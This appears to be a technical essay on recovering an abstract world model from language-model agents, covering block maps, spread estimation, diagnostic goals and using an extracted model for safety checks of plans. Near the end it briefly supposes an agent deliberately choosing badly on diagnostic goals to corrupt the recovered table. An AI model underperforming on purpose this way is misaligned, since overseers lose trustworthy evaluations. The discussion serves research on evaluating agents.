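| check that blocks recur | none beyond existing logs | transcripts leave a block and never return |
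| measure success on deep block goals | 139,200 steps | the agent stops or gets stuck before its tries are complete |
| ask the diagnostic goals | 864 to 7,344 choices | choices switch back and forth as the threshold rises |
| compare with held-out frequencies | 9,600 steps | gaps exceed what the known errors allow |

The resource requirements are derived below. Nearly all the resources go to running the agent and its environment, and very few to asking questions.

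### Labels and simple maps

Labels are most reliable when they come from outside the conversation, for example from a ticketing system that records when a ticket closes. If a second language model has to read the status from the transcript, its mistakes become part of φ.

*Derivation.* Suppose 5% of the transcripts in the "diagnosed" block are new tickets that the reader misjudged. A fix resolves new tickets with probability 0.1 and diagnosed ones with probability 0.8, so the block's average falls only from 0.8 to 0.765. But the within-block spread η depends on the largest difference between transcripts in the block, so it rises from 0 to 0.35.

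The simplest map keeps only the last few messages. Mustakim and Lehnert tested such maps in their game of hot and cold. They computed a policy from starting points within three steps of the goal, then started the agent 50 steps away. The agent made many more wrong moves when it remembered one or two steps than when it remembered four. It also did worse when it remembered more than four, because it kept meeting sequences that had never come up near the goal, where it moved at random.

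In another of their examples, the agent sees a sign at the start that points left or right, then sees nothing until it reaches the goal. Three abstract states are enough, one for each direction and one for the goal. *(Derivation.)* A map that keeps only the last four steps loses the sign at the fifth step. A support agent has the same problem if the customer mentions the router model only in the first message.

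### Learned maps

Researchers have trained neural networks to find abstractions since at least 2019. DeepMDP trains a network to predict rewards and its own next internal state, and Deep Bisimulation for Control trains distances between internal states to match a bisimulation metric. Rosas notes that such methods usually estimate their losses from samples. The loss can therefore be low even if the abstraction fails in states that were not sampled.

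*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) builds a map for language-model agents by replacing the transcript with a short summary, which a deterministic Python program updates after every step. A language model proposes programs, and a genetic algorithm selects among them. The agent itself stays fixed. A program is acceptable if the agent keeps at least 90% of the success rate it has with the full history and reads fewer tokens than it did with the initial program.

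They tested the method with a GPT-5.6 Luna agent on ten families of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. In the best case, picking up an object and putting it somewhere, the average input fell from 281 tokens to 82. Over three runs on 254 new task instances, the success rate was 0.819 with the summaries and 0.802 with full histories, a difference well within the noise. Keeping only recent messages, with about the same number of tokens, gave a success rate of 0.719. In two families, the search found nothing much better than a list of recent steps.

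Chittepu and colleagues also hid parts of the summary from the agent to see which it needed. Hiding the fields that track progress lowered success by 36 percentage points. In the cleaning tasks, hiding the record of which objects were already clean lowered the success rate from 0.73 to 0.04, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until time ran out. The agent had never mentioned these records in its reasoning, so reading an agent's reasoning is a poor way to find out which distinctions it uses. Hiding the target object made no difference, but only because the prompt already stated it.

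These programs are good candidates for φ because anyone can read them. But they preserve one agent's success and, as Chittepu and colleagues say, need not preserve the dynamics. The earlier example of three diagnosed tickets with equal values shows how much such a grouping can hide. Even a short summary can also have a huge number of possible values.

*Derivation.* The summary for picking up and placing an object lists the places the agent has already searched. In a house with 20 places to search, this list alone has 2²⁰ possible values, about a million. The list also only grows during a search, so the agent can't return to an earlier value. To get usable blocks, one would have to reduce the list to something like "still searching" or "target found", and then estimate the spread again.

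In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, a language model proposes facts after each episode, such as "there is a hole at (3, 0)". The method then replays the episode and keeps a fact only if it makes the model's predictions of the next step more accurate. Selecting facts by predictive accuracy is closer to what a necessity theorem requires, but each fact is checked on the same episode it was proposed from. Checking on different transcripts would be safer. The agent earned higher total rewards than several alternatives in three text environments. The paper also includes a bound on lost value, but only as motivation, and does not estimate any of the bound's error terms.

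An abstraction can also predict observations well but preserve the wrong information. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, points out that two histories can give the same predictions about future observations and still differ in the value of an action, if the reward depends on something the agent doesn't observe. For block goals, the predictions must therefore include the labels, even if the transcript never mentions them.

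| Method | What the map preserves | What is known about its error |
|---|---|---|
| Rosas | rewards and transitions, approximately | a proved bound on value, if the transition probabilities are known |
| Mustakim and Lehnert | rewards and transitions in states that certain policies visit | a proved bound on value, if the errors in those states are known |
| DeepMDP and Deep Bisimulation for Control | rewards and transitions, approximately | losses measured on samples |
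| *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning* | facts that improve prediction | rewards measured in tests |
| Chittepu and colleagues | one agent's success | success measured in tests |

None of these methods gives a certified error for a language-model agent in an environment with unknown probabilities. Rosas's certificate comes closest because it uses a bisimulation metric, which also bounds the within-block spread. But Rosas validated it in small environments with a full list of states. For other environments, Rosas suggests estimating the metric from samples, which makes the certificate an estimate too.

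### Estimating the spread

If the environment is software, one can copy it at a given moment, take the same action in many copies and count which blocks follow. About 400 repetitions estimate a probability to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. With 20 transcripts from each block, this takes 6 × 20 × 4 × 400 = 192,000 steps. Nobody can replay a moment with a human customer, so there one can only compare groups of transcripts, such as English and French ones, and will miss any difference unrelated to the grouping.

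*Derivation.* Noise makes the estimated spread too large. If all 20 transcripts had a probability of exactly 0.5, their estimates would still cover a range of about 0.09, which looks like an η of nearly 0.05. Measuring the highest and lowest transcripts again with fresh samples mostly solves this. Missing rare transcripts makes the estimate too small, which is harder to fix. A sample of 20 has a 0.82 probability of missing a kind of transcript that makes up 1% of a block. Even if 300 transcripts include no outlier, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that outliers make up less than 1% of the transcripts this sampling method produces. An agent with a reason to look for outliers may find many more, as with the duplicate tickets.

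Sampling can therefore show that a spread is large but can't prove that it is small. If the spread is large, we can look for what separates the transcripts with the highest values from those with the lowest, and split the block along that difference.

The test result also depends on which agent produced the transcripts. Mustakim and Lehnert, whose error measure depends on the policy, describe an infinite row of positions with a reward at the left end. For a policy that always moves left, two abstract states are enough, one for the goal and one for everything else. A policy that always moves right never sees the reward, so all positions can be merged into one state with no measured error. *(Derivation.)* Logs from a support agent that never orders parts likewise contain no evidence against merging tickets whose part is in stock with tickets whose part no longer exists. Some of the sampled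 steps should therefore use actions chosen at random.

### Returning to blocks and completing the tries

Counting how often transcripts in existing logs leave each block and later return to it shows whether blocks recur. If transcripts never return, φ probably records something that only accumulates, like the list of searched places. Dropping that information may restore recurrence, though with a larger spread. A reset can also help.

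Even if states recur in the logs, the agent may not be able to return to one 50 times when a goal requires it. Success at a diagnostic goal depends on choosing the better half and then completing the tries, and measuring these separately takes less effort.

*Derivation.* Suppose the agent completes all 50 tries with probability c, whichever half it chose and however the tries turn out. Its chance of success is then c times the chance of the half it chose, so its failure rate is at least 1 − c. If it gives up, gets stuck or runs out of context on one try in 100, c is 0.61. To keep the failure rate below 0.1, it must lose fewer than about one try in 475. If it completes all 50 tries in each of 29 runs, c is above 0.9 with 95% confidence. At four steps per try, each run takes 200 steps, so testing all 24 pairs of block and action takes 24 × 29 × 200 = 139,200 steps.

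An unreliable agent weakens the guarantee less than one might expect. If its choices are perfect but c is 0.61, the error bound for a transition with probability 0.5 rises only from 0.075 to 0.091. However, an agent's history can grow very long over many steps. In a gridworld task with up to 576 steps, Chittepu and colleagues found that the full history reached 27,500 tokens per call, while the summary stayed at about 250. An agent may therefore need a good summary to complete the deep goals at all.

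### Asking the diagnostic goals

*Derivation.* Six blocks and four actions give 6 × 4 × 6 = 144 transitions and, with 51 thresholds each, 7,344 diagnostic goals. The number of goals grows as n|A|K² for K blocks, so 60 blocks would need 734,400. A binary search over the thresholds reduces the 7,344 goals to 864. The agent responds to each goal with a single action, after which the tester can stop it.

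With a failure rate of 0.1, the earlier bound on the total variation distance for a whole row is 0.17, which is rather loose. Reducing the bound to 0.05 takes 556 tries. The number of questions rises only to 1,440, but the agent must lose fewer than one try in about 5,300.

Asking a language model such questions brings its own difficulties, because the order or wording of the options may influence its choice. A few checks help:

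- Swap the actions that signal the two halves, and the order in which the goal mentions them. The estimate should stay the same.
- Ask about every threshold for some of the transitions. The agent should switch once, from "more than k" to "at most k". A binary search would hide any further switches.
- Add up the estimates in each row. For a perfect agent and exact blocks, the six estimates add up to between 0.88 and 1.12 *(derivation)*. An agent that always chooses "at most k" gives a sum of zero.
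- Start from several transcripts in the same block. Large differences between the answers show that the agent treats those transcripts differently.

If the agent randomises, the tester has to repeat each question and use the share of times it chooses each half.

### Comparing the table with the world

Finally, the tester compares the recovered table with how often each transition happens in transcripts they have not used before. With 400 samples for each pair of block and action, this takes 9,600 steps.

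Kim warns against treating a model's success at predicting passive recordings as evidence about what would happen under other actions. *(Derivation.)* In the earlier example with software and hardware problems, an agent that tried fixes only on software problems would log a success rate of 0.8, whereas fixes on randomly chosen tickets succeed at a rate of 0.7. The held-out transcripts should therefore also include random actions.

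*Derivation.* With η = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the theorem for approximate blocks allows an error of up to 0.125 after 50 tries. Sampling adds about 0.05, so a measured error well above 0.17 means one of the assumptions is false. The spread may be larger than it seemed, or the agent may be less competent than assumed.

The agent may also have false beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is competent by the standards of its own world model, rather than in reality, the same questions recover that model with the same error bound. An agent that believes fixes work 90% of the time will switch near 45 out of 50, and the held-out frequencies will show that it is wrong. The questions are useful even when the tester already knows the true probabilities, because those don't reveal what the agent believes. As Richens and colleagues note, an agent may also have a good model but plan badly with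 it. The questions can then miss what it knows, and examining its internal states may work better.

### Do sequence models merge the right histories?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether trained models treat equivalent histories alike. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. The true state is the current intersection and the destination.

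Two tests use the Myhill–Nerode idea that histories are equivalent when they allow the same continuations. The compression test takes two routes that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes to two different states and finds the shortest continuations that are possible from one state but not from the other. It then checks whether the model accepts those continuations after the route to the first state and rejects them after the route to the second.

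| Training routes | Next turn is valid | Intersection read correctly from the network | Compression | Distinction (share recognised) | Valid routes when half the turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| shortest paths with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The first two columns of results suggest that all three models have learned the map, but the other columns show large differences. When 1% of turns were detours, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest paths fell from 99% to 69%. Correct next steps are weak evidence that a model has learned the map, because most states allow mostly the same moves. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 disks,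 a model that picks columns at random makes a valid move in over 99% of states without using any information about the board.

The distinction test matters more for a necessity theorem, because a competent agent may distinguish more situations than its goals require. The model trained on random walks, for example, failed the compression test for half the states, but it distinguished different states almost perfectly and handled detours well. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, but poor compression isn't evidence against the theorems.

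The compression test is also strict. *(Derivation.)* It counts a continuation as accepted if the model gives each token a probability above 0.01, so two routes can fail the test because one token has a probability of 0.011 after the first route and 0.009 after the second. Exact bisimulation fails over equally small differences. A version of the test that measures the size of the difference would suit approximate blocks better.

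Vafa and colleagues found similar results when language models solved puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction. Current models are far more capable, so these scores are weak evidence of how they would do. The tests would still be useful for checking a proposed φ, with blocks in place of intersections.

### Are current agents competent enough?

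The theorem assumes a failure rate δ on all block goals up to depth n. In March 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon, which is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take.

A time horizon determines neither the failure rate δ nor the depth n. A success rate of one half means an average failure rate of 0.5 if a perfect agent would always complete the tasks, but zero if a perfect agent would also succeed only half the time. The average also doesn't determine the failure rate on the worst goal. Nor does a task's length determine its depth, since a task that takes a person ten hours could be one difficult proof or several hundred easy steps.

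As a rough estimate, if we assume that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, the tasks it completes 90% of the time are about 15% as long as those it completes half the time. The one-half level is especially unhelpful for either-or goals, because an agent can reach half the best possible chance of success by tossing a coin.

The household tasks are closer to block goals, because each consists of a few sub-goals in a fixed order. With full histories, the agent in Chittepu and colleagues' experiments heated an object and put it in the right place 78% of the time. *(Derivation.)* If this takes four sub-goals (find, take, heat and place) and failures are independent, the agent achieves each with probability 0.94. It would achieve 101 such sub-goals in a row about 0.2% of the time. The estimate is crude, because searching a house is harder than repeating a familiar action,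 and GPT-5.6 Luna is not the strongest model available. Results also varied between runs. In one family of science tasks, the same agent with the same full histories scored 0.42, 0.92 and 0.58.

So testers can't assume the competence premise holds for current agents. They have to measure it on the block goals themselves, because existing benchmarks don't test it. If an agent can't complete 50 tries, testers can still use Nayebi's bets against lotteries, though these test prediction rather than success at goals.

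## Judging what an abstract guarantee is worth

The theorem over blocks applies to an agent that passes all these tests, but the guarantee may still be worth very little. For example, if every transcript is in one block, any agent passes.

### Models that predict nothing

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, meet the same problem in a theory of emergence. They call a coarse description of a system informationally closed if knowing the fine detail does not improve predictions of the coarse future. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) uses this condition to define an emergent level. The aim is to find descriptions that work like software, which follows its own rules regardless of what the transistors are doing. But a constant also satisfies the condition, and so does pure noise, because nothing else in a system helps to predict an independent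 coin toss. Rosas and colleagues detect both cases by grouping histories that predict the same future, since a constant or pure noise produces only one group.

This test misses groupings that are almost noise, so it is better to measure predictability in bits. Geiger (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains*, surveys measures of this kind for processes without actions. With actions, a natural version is

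gain = H(Z′) − H(Z′ | Z, A).

H(Z′) is the entropy of the next block for someone who knows only how often each block comes up. H(Z′ | Z, A) is the average entropy that remains once they also know the current block and the action.

*Derivation.* Suppose an agent takes its two actions equally often at random. The gain then depends on the grouping as follows:

| Grouping | Gain from the block | Further gain from the action | Total, in bits |
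|---|---|---|---|
| everything in one block | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| last message has an odd or even number of letters; same again with probability 0.52 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| customer's line is up or down; stays as it is with probability 0.95, whatever the agent does | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| customer's line is up or down; the agent switches it on or off, which works with probability 0.95 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
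| new, diagnosed, resolved or escalated tickets | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.04 |

All five groupings can be exact bisimulations. The third shows why it helps to split the total. A model of that environment predicts well only because the line rarely changes, and it contains nothing about what actions do.

Errors in the recovered table also reduce the gain. *(Derivation.)* With a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the theorem allows an error of 0.074 for the odd-or-even grouping. An error of that size loses about 0.016 bits, so the recovered table could predict much worse than the block frequencies alone. For the customer's line, the allowed error is 0.033, which reduces the 0.71-bit gain by at most 0.03 bits.

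Anyone who claims that an agent contains an abstract model should therefore report the recovered table's gain on held-out transcripts. The gain is the average of log₂(P̂/f) over the transitions in those transcripts, where P̂ is the table's estimated probability of the block that came next and f is that block's overall frequency. Estimates of zero should first be raised slightly, because a single observed transition with P̂ = 0 would make the average negative infinity.

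A large gain isn't enough either. Geiger notes that leaving every state separate trivially maximises measures like this one. *(Derivation.)* With whole transcripts as states, the gain can reach about 15,600 bits after 1,000 tokens, but nearly all of it arises because the next transcript begins with the current one. Reports of the gain should also give the number of blocks. One method in the survey subtracts a penalty proportional to the entropy of the blocks.

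### Harms without a label

The next objection is that the tester chooses the labels and may leave out a harm. Two transcripts in the same block can then differ in that harm, and the theorem implies nothing about whether the agent can foresee it.

*Derivation.* In the example with four blocks, suppose every fix is a factory reset and half of the diagnosed tickets come from customers whose transcripts show they have no backup. A fix resolves both kinds of ticket with probability 0.8, so the four blocks form a bisimulation. An agent could do very well on every block goal, and yield an accurate table, while erasing the data of half the customers it helped.

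Adding the label "data lost" splits "resolved" into two blocks, and the resulting five blocks no longer form a bisimulation. A fix leads to "resolved, data lost" with probability 0.8 for customers without a backup and 0 for the others, so the within-block spread η rises from 0 to 0.4. Splitting the diagnosed tickets by whether the customer has a backup removes this spread. If customers mention their backups when they open a ticket, the new tickets have to be split too, which makes seven blocks.

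Merging actions can hide the same harm. If a harmless restart resolves as many tickets as a factory reset, both can count as "fix", and the table is the same whichever one the agent prefers.

*Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) considers planners whose models leave out some outcomes of their actions. An omitted outcome can put the agent in a state where stopping to replan is risky. The paper argues for adding detail to the states that lead to these risky states, rather than to the risky states themselves. Similarly, splitting "resolved" only records the loss of data, and predicting the loss also requires splitting "diagnosed".

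This objection has no complete answer. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, regard some incompleteness as inevitable in any model of a complex setting. The best reply is that the labels are public, so anyone who thinks a harm is missing can add a label for it and see which blocks split.

Another way to look for missing labels is to give someone who doesn't know φ pairs of transcripts from the same block and ask whether one outcome is worse than the other. This will usually miss rare harms, because a sample of 300 transcripts has only a 3% chance of including a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000. *(Derivation.)*

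### Has the difficulty only moved?

The original theorem requires competence at a number of goals that grows with the number of states. The restated version instead requires a map φ and evidence that its spread is small, which may be just as hard to obtain.

*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives this complaint some mathematical support. For processes without actions and with known probabilities, efficient algorithms find the exactly bisimilar states. But deciding whether small changes to the probabilities would make two processes bisimilar is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is efficient in every case. Also, if one process is within ε of a second in this sense, and the second is within ε of a third, the first need not be within 2ε of the third. A tester who merges states in two stages therefore can't always add the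 two errors to bound the total.

Testers don't need the best grouping, only one that is good enough, and they can investigate whether a given grouping qualifies by studying the environment, without access to the agent. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) describes a similar approach for continuous environments with unknown probabilities. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez train a neural network that produces a small discrete model, then use sampled runs to bound the bisimulation distance between the model and the environment. Their map from environment states to model states has to preserve labels.

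However, Delgrange and colleagues bound an average error over the states that one particular policy visits. As with Mustakim and Lehnert's error measure, the bound may not hold for an agent that visits other states. Testing without the agent therefore works best in a simulator that testers can start from any state. Without such a simulator, they need to know roughly which states the agent will visit.

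Ordinary logs are enough for a simpler test. Geiger describes a search for good groupings that minimises a difference between two entropies. With actions added, it is

H(Z′ | Z, A) − H(Z′ | X, A),

where X is the raw state. This is the amount of information about the next block that the grouping hides, and it is zero for a bisimulation. To test for it, train a predictor that reads the whole transcript and see whether it forecasts the next block better than the block table does. If it does, the blocks hide something. If it doesn't, the predictor may simply be poor.

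*Derivation.* If fixes work with probability 0.8 on software problems and 0.6 on hardware problems, and both are equally common, merging them into the block "diagnosed" loses 0.035 bits of information per fix about whether the fix works. A perfect predictor would need about 320 held-out fixes for its advantage over one that uses only the block to reach two standard errors. But this measure is also an average. If one ticket in 10,000 is a duplicate that a fix always resolves, such tickets add less than 0.0001 bits but double η.

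Geiger points out that almost no processes fit a given grouping exactly, so testers should expect to find some hidden information. A claim that they find none is suspect unless the environment is a program whose code guarantees there is none.

Abstraction replaces the original difficulty with a more manageable one. Nobody could test competence at a separate set of goals for every pair of transcripts, but a test can rule out a proposed φ in an afternoon. However, someone who measures the spread by replaying actions from many transcripts has also measured the block table, so the agent's choices then mainly show what the agent believes.

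### Whose model is it?

"World model" is a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that people use it for learned simulators and video generators, among other things, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean only a table of probabilities that the agent's choices determine.

Virgo and colleagues use the term in a much weaker sense. They treat the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines. The agent's internal state determines its action. The environment responds with a new state and a sensor reading, and the reading updates the agent's internal state. An observer chooses a "good set" of combinations of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset, R, that the two machines can never leave once they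 are in it.

The observer then uses R to attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in internal state x, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. These beliefs must change consistently, which means that the agent's next belief must include every state its action could lead to from the states it considers possible, except those that conflict with the sensor reading. The next belief may include more, which amounts to forgetting. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs defined this way are consistent exactly when the machines can't leave R. The proof is short because both conditions require every combination in R to lead to a combination in R.

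*Derivation.* Suppose a room warms by 1°C per step when the heating is on and cools by 1°C per step when it is off. A thermostat turns the heating on at 19°C or below, turns it off at 21°C or above, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Starting on at 19°C, it cycles through four combinations: on at 19 or 20, and off at 21 or 20. If R is the set of these four combinations, the thermostat believes when it is on that the temperature is 19 or 20. A reading of 20 then rules out 19, but the thermostat stays on, so it still believes "19 or 20". If the good set is everything from 18 to 22, the observer could also choose a larger R, under which the same thermostat, when on, would believe that the temperature is between 18 and 21.

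Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem can guarantee very little. Their extreme example is a doorstop, which has only one internal state. It counts as a good regulator with a single, unchanging belief about an environment that can be as complicated as the observer likes. A detective who eliminates suspects is at the other extreme, with beliefs that depend on the evidence. The theorem covers both, and in each case the observer supplies the environment's dynamics rather than recovering them from the agent.

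Decision theorists have attributed beliefs even more freely. Richens and colleagues remark that one can sometimes fit a world model and a utility function to an agent that acts completely at random.

*(Derivation.)* The theorem over blocks implies that if the same choices are competent in two environments with the same blocks, the recovered table must be close to both true tables. The true tables therefore can't differ by more than the sum of their error bounds. A doorstop, by contrast, works in any environment where it keeps the door open, however much those environments differ otherwise.

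But an agent can yield this table without using it to plan. *(Derivation.)* With four blocks, two actions and 50 tries, an agent could memorise the correct first action for each of the 1,632 diagnostic goals and act at random afterwards. Cifuentes proved that acting at random is good enough for the rest of such a goal, so this agent would yield the same table as one that plans. A tester could tell the two agents apart by setting other block goals on which acting at random does badly, such as resolving three tickets in a row.

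### Checking plans against an extracted model

Richens and colleagues suggest a use for their theorem in AI safety. Several safety proposals require an accurate model of the environment, for example to check whether an agent's plan is safe before it is carried out. But agents may become capable in environments that their overseers can't model. The theorem implies that overseers could extract a model from the agent itself, and that this model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable.

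A block-level model supports part of this.

| Question about a plan | Can the block table answer it? |
|---|---|
| How likely is it to resolve the ticket within ten steps? | yes, with an error that can grow with the number of steps |
| Which of two plans leads to fewer escalations? | yes, if the difference is larger than the error |
| Will it erase the customer's data? | only if there is a label for lost data and the blocks predict it |
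| How likely is an outcome that follows an action once in 1,000 times? | to within 10%, only at a goal depth of about 222,000 |
| Would a different fix have saved this customer's data? | no |
| Which plan will the agent choose? | no, because the table describes the environment |

There is good theory for the questions an abstraction can answer. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (Bartoletti, Murgia and Zunino, 2021) studies a logic for statements such as "with probability at least 0.9, the ticket is closed within 20 steps". If such a statement holds in one state, it also holds approximately in any approximately bisimilar state, with an error that grows only linearly with the number of steps.

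The errors can still be too large for the guarantee to be useful. *(Derivation.)* Suppose the plan is to ask questions about each new ticket until it is diagnosed and then try a fix. Take the version of the example where a fix on a diagnosed ticket leads to an escalation with probability 0.2. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the recovered value of that probability could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.26. The true chance of getting through ten diagnosed tickets with one successful fix each is 0.11, but the estimate from the table could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.22.

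The question about a different fix is harder because it concerns what would have happened to the same customer. Nayebi proves that even a perfect transition table is not generally enough to answer such questions.

*Derivation.* Suppose two kinds of fix each erase the data of half the customers. In one world, both fixes erase the same customers' data. In another, the second fix erases the data of exactly those customers the first would spare. The two worlds have identical transition tables. But if the first fix has just erased a customer's data, the chance that the second fix would have saved it is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second.

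This matters for safety because *Counterfactual harm* (2022) argues that algorithms without counterfactual objectives can't reason robustly about harm. Richens and colleagues mention harm among the concepts a world model could help with, but say that simulating counterfactuals requires further assumptions about structure.

Extracting a model is most valuable when overseers don't understand the environment, but to use the theorem over blocks, they must know enough about it to choose labels and bound the spread. They don't need a full model for this, since they can use logs and a good predictor to find what a grouping hides. They still can't use the theorem when they know nothing about the environment and the agent knows everything.

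The theorem also assumes that the agent is trying to succeed. An agent that deliberately chose badly on the diagnostic goals would violate the competence assumption, and its table could contain anything. Overseers could detect this by comparing the table with held-out frequencies, but only for transitions they can observe themselves.

### A checklist for reading such a claim

- How many blocks are there, and does the agent return to them?
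- Who chose the labels, did they do so before looking at the agent, and which harms are missing?
- How many bits does the recovered table gain over block frequencies on held-out transcripts, and how much of that comes from knowing the action?
- How large is the within-block spread, and whose behavior produced the transcripts used to measure it?
- Did anyone measure the agent's failure rate on deep block goals, or did they assume it?
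- Is the error bound smaller than the probabilities that matter, and over how many steps will anyone use the table?
- Does "contains a model" mean that the agent's choices determine the table, that an observer can attribute beliefs to the agent, or that the agent plans with the table?
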